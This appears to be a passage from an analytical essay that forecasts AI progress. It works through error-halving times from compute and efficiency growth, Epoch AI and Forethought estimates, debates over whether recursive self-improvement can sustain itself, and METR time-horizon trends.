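### The halving time

Suppose that the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor g every year. Suppose also that efficiency improves by a factor e, so that next year's methods need only 1/e as much compute for the same result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g × e a year. With a compute exponent of a, halving the error takes 2^a times the effective compute, so the number of years T satisfies

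(g × e)^T = 2^a

Taking logarithms gives the halving time:

T = a × ln 2 / (ln g + ln e)

The table works this out for the exponents of the 2020 ImageNet fit and the 2022 revision.

| Yearly growth in compute (g) | Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | Halving time, exponent 9 | Halving time, exponent 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | none | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
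| 2.5-fold | none | 6.8 years | 9.5 years |

These figures only illustrate the formula. Nobody increases the compute of ImageNet classifiers fivefold every year, and the threefold efficiency gain is an estimate for language models. The exponent of 9 refers to operations per pass, so combining it with the growth of training compute assumes that the two rise together. If the error has a floor, each halving takes longer than the one before.

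Converting compute into time makes the uncertainty look smaller. The 95% interval of the 2020 fit spans a hundredfold range in the compute needed to halve the error. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, halving the error would take between 1.8 and 3.6 years.

The exponent of 12.5 already includes some progress in methods because its regression has no year term, so combining it with a separate efficiency gain counts that progress twice. Adding the year raises the exponent to 15.5 and gives an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the halving time is then 4.5 years. Combining the same efficiency gain with 12.5 gives 3.6 years, which is too short. Using 12.5 alone gives 5.4 years, which is too long because a tenfold increase in compute came with only nine months of progress in methods in the 2022 data, but would come with 17 months of it at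 fivefold growth. The exponent of 9 doesn't have this problem, because adding the year left it unchanged.

### How fast compute grows

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. With an exponent of 9 and a threefold annual efficiency gain, that range gives halving times of 2.2 to 2.5 years, so the growth rate matters much less here than the exponent.

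Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that this growth will continue at four to five times a year until 2030. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time of the projection. With no gain in efficiency, that increase would cut the error by slightly more than half under the ninth power and by 42% under an exponent of 12.5.

In the same projection, the total computing power of installed AI chips grows more slowly, rising 2.3-fold a year. Training runs can outgrow this supply for a while because the largest ones occupy only about 2.5% of it. If the two growth rates held, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five to seven years. Growth in training runs would have to slow well before that, since companies also need chips for experiments and for serving their users.

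According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, in a surge led by Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The table's last row therefore describes a future in which methods stop improving and the largest training runs take up a constant share of new chips.

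One company's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although this includes the cost of serving users. The size of the largest data center may also limit growth. According to Epoch AI, the record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs that grow fivefold a year will eventually have to last longer or use several sites at once.

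The compute behind the best models can also grow at a different rate from the compute used in the largest runs. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a fifth of that.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of e vary much more than estimates of g. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates from several fields as doubling times, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve. The last column gives the equivalent yearly gains.

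| Task | Doubling time | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Training language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months | 4- to 8-fold |
| Training Go programs | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Running language models, by cost | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The usual threefold figure comes from the estimate for training language models. That estimate covers only base models, so it leaves out gains from later training and better prompting. The estimate for running models overstates the gain, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running, or a fourfold gain a year.

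Patel and Han measured gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models between 2019 and 2025, which together give a lower rate of about 1.9-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the halving time for an exponent of 9 is 2.8 years instead of 2.3. Multiplying the two gains is reasonable because Patel and Han found that they were mostly independent. Adding a separate effect for the model recipe and one for the data set accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores.

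The 12.0 may be too high for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully filtered text. Patel and Han suggest that a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, since strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. The 3.7 probably understates the value of better model designs. Training a larger model can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research on model design has gone into preventing this. Such work may save little compute at 10^19 FLOP, but a run of 10^26 FLOP might fail without it. In the formula, its benefit then appears as growth in compute, g, although researchers had to improve their methods to use the extra compute.

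### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods save a larger proportion of compute as models grow, as the Transformer did compared with the LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of this using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

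In this example, the gain grows as about the 0.11 power of compute, so effective compute grows as the 1.11 power of actual compute. A compute exponent of 9 for the old design becomes about 8.1 for the new one. The measured efficiency gain also depends partly on how fast compute was growing. If growth in compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the efficiency gain would shrink, and the halving time would lengthen by more than the formula predicts.

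Davidson gives an example of how a company might measure the gain from new methods. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The gain then appears to be about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain without the extra compute, the company has to use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

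Someone who expects compute to keep tripling can use 3.3, but someone who expects it to stay constant should use 2.5. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. All the numbers are invented, though, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

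The halving-time formula treats g and e as constants. If AI systems do more of the research that improves efficiency, however, each better model could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about whether it could keep accelerating without more hardware. Many of their models, Davidson explains, depend on a number r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

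If efficiency doubles every eight months while research effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5. In a simple model, efficiency grows as the 1.5 power of all the research done so far, so each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last. If AI then does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the research done each month, the next doubling takes 1.6/2, or 0.8, times as long as the last. Doublings continue to speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. At an r of 0.5, for example, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, and therefore twice as long.

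Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1. The argument starts from AI systems that can do every part of AI research. Companies could soon run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers, which would immediately speed up progress. To judge whether progress would then keep accelerating, Forethought compares past efficiency gains with growth in the number of human researchers and finds that efficiency has probably grown faster. If so, AI could become far more capable within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

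Researchers also had far more compute for experiments every year. If some of the efficiency gains came from that compute, dividing by the growth in researchers alone makes r too high. Forethought treats limited compute as a major obstacle but expects better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need.

Training time also limits the pace of progress. If each new generation takes three months to train, no amount of research can produce more than four generations a year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinitely fast at a finite date unless the time for each trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but the most extreme curves in many economic models would require training times to collapse.

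*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One reason is that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores suggested. Another is that more AI activity has produced only a little more research. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, according to *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026).

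If these two numbers lie on a power law, ten times the tokens brings 25% more experiments, and doubling the number of experiments takes about 1,200 times the tokens. The exponent is even higher than nine. But experiments need chips as well as ideas, so the small increase may be due more to a shortage of compute than to a lack of useful work by the AI systems. The AI systems may also have helped choose better experiments, which a count doesn't measure.

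### Where the compute exponent enters

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models research labor as proportional to the level of software. A company that makes its AI researchers twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips. The compute exponent doesn't affect this, because the additional copies don't have to be smarter.

Naam disputes the value of the copies. In the experiments Naam reviews, running many agents in parallel solved problems faster but helped much less with harder problems. If progress in AI requires new concepts, more copies of the same model may not find them, and research output will depend on making the model itself better. The strength of the loop is then

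strength = (1/a) × m × r

If effective compute rises by 1%, performance improves by 1/a percent, where a is the compute exponent. If performance improves by 1%, research output rises by m percent. The loop sustains itself if r × m/a is at least 1. With an r of 1.5, m has to be at least 6 for a compute exponent of 9, and at least about 13 for the exponent of 20 found for language-model loss.

Such values are possible because small improvements in accuracy can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a problem requires ten correct steps in a row. Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 70% makes success 29 times as likely and cuts the error rate from 50% to 30%, so m is about 6.6. But between 90% and 99% accuracy, m is only about 0.4, because the model already solves a third of the problems at 90%. The strength of the same loop can therefore vary greatly from one stage to another.

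Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same principle in richer models, where acceleration depends on the product of the strengths of all the links in each loop. Their rough calculation puts the loops below the self-sustaining level but suggests that the loops are getting stronger. This isn't independent support for Naam, whose chart of the loop's strength cites their model. In a research note from METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates very loose. The most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, which is roughly what m and r describe together. The two economists list several reasons an acceleration could end early, such as shortages of data or compute for experiments, but can't rule out a long and rapid one.

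Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of accelerating progress, but that was harder to maintain by the end of November, after OpenAI published its training losses and METR reported on Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarizes METR's report, which Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. By that estimate, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress in that year without it. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

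Faster progress doesn't settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that more compute or more human effort can produce rapid growth even when the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, and that a self-sustaining loop can start too slowly to be noticed. AI assistance could also have given Anthropic a one-time speedup without making each further improvement come sooner.

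The disagreement is also about cost. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Smith also quotes a reply to the skeptics from Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from weak to superhuman within a few years because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. AI research is only partly like this, because a program can check whether a change lowers a small model's loss, but a gain that appears only at large scale requires a large and expensive test.

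Naam's estimate is for the loop in 2026, when people still do part of the research, while Forethought's is for a loop without people. The loop could be too weak now and strong enough later, which is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Naam doubts this because full automation wouldn't remove the diminishing returns. A constant e based on recent data is defensible in a forecast of the next year or two. If the forecast extends past the automation of AI research, the choice between these arguments matters far more than whether the compute exponent is 9 or 12.5.

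### Trends fitted directly to dates

Other forecasters plot a measure of capability against release dates and extend the line, without estimating a compute exponent. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes people with the relevant skills. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published under the same title, gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

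The horizon doubled ten to eleven times in the six years from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which matches METR's headline rate of one doubling every seven months. It doubled almost four more times in the next year or so, up to the release of Opus 4.6, or about once every three months. The later rate is less certain because few of METR's tasks take people as many hours as Opus 4.6's horizon.

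A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6. Those doublings take a little over two years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

A trend plotted against time also depends on how fast compute grows, even though the chart doesn't show compute. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months because compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. If growth in compute then fell to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold and the doubling time would lengthen to 9.4 months. Someone extending the line couldn't predict this slowdown from the horizon data alone.

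Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper. It then checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. These three measures cover many of the same models, and developers may train for similar tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

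A forecast depends on what caused the acceleration. The post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from developers rapidly increasing RL until it used nearly as much compute as pretraining. They can do this only once. If this one-time increase explains the acceleration, the trend returns to its old slope at a higher level, and every later milestone arrives less than a year earlier than it would have. If the slope has changed permanently, the gap between the old and new dates grows with each milestone.

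The one-time explanation fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's ECI trend became steeper later than OpenAI's because Anthropic started large-scale RL later. A line through the best models, regardless of company, can make two such changes look like one long acceleration. But METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 to AI assistance. According to the passage Smith quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that doesn't rule out RL, which a company can expand by moving compute from pretraining. Anthropic's trend should stay at its new slope or flatten once RL has caught up if nostalgebraist is right, but it may become steeper still as the assistance improves if METR is right.

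RL doesn't explain the 2026 break in OpenAI's training loss, because that loss is measured on base models before RL. A forecaster who had treated RL as the only source of acceleration would have missed the break.

Neither method can predict when AI will gain an ability that hasn't begun to improve. Epoch AI made this point in its projections for 2030. Its example was proving a substantial new theorem without help, a task on which AI had improved little with scale. In the autumn of 2026, as Patel wrote in the passage Smith quotes, a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.
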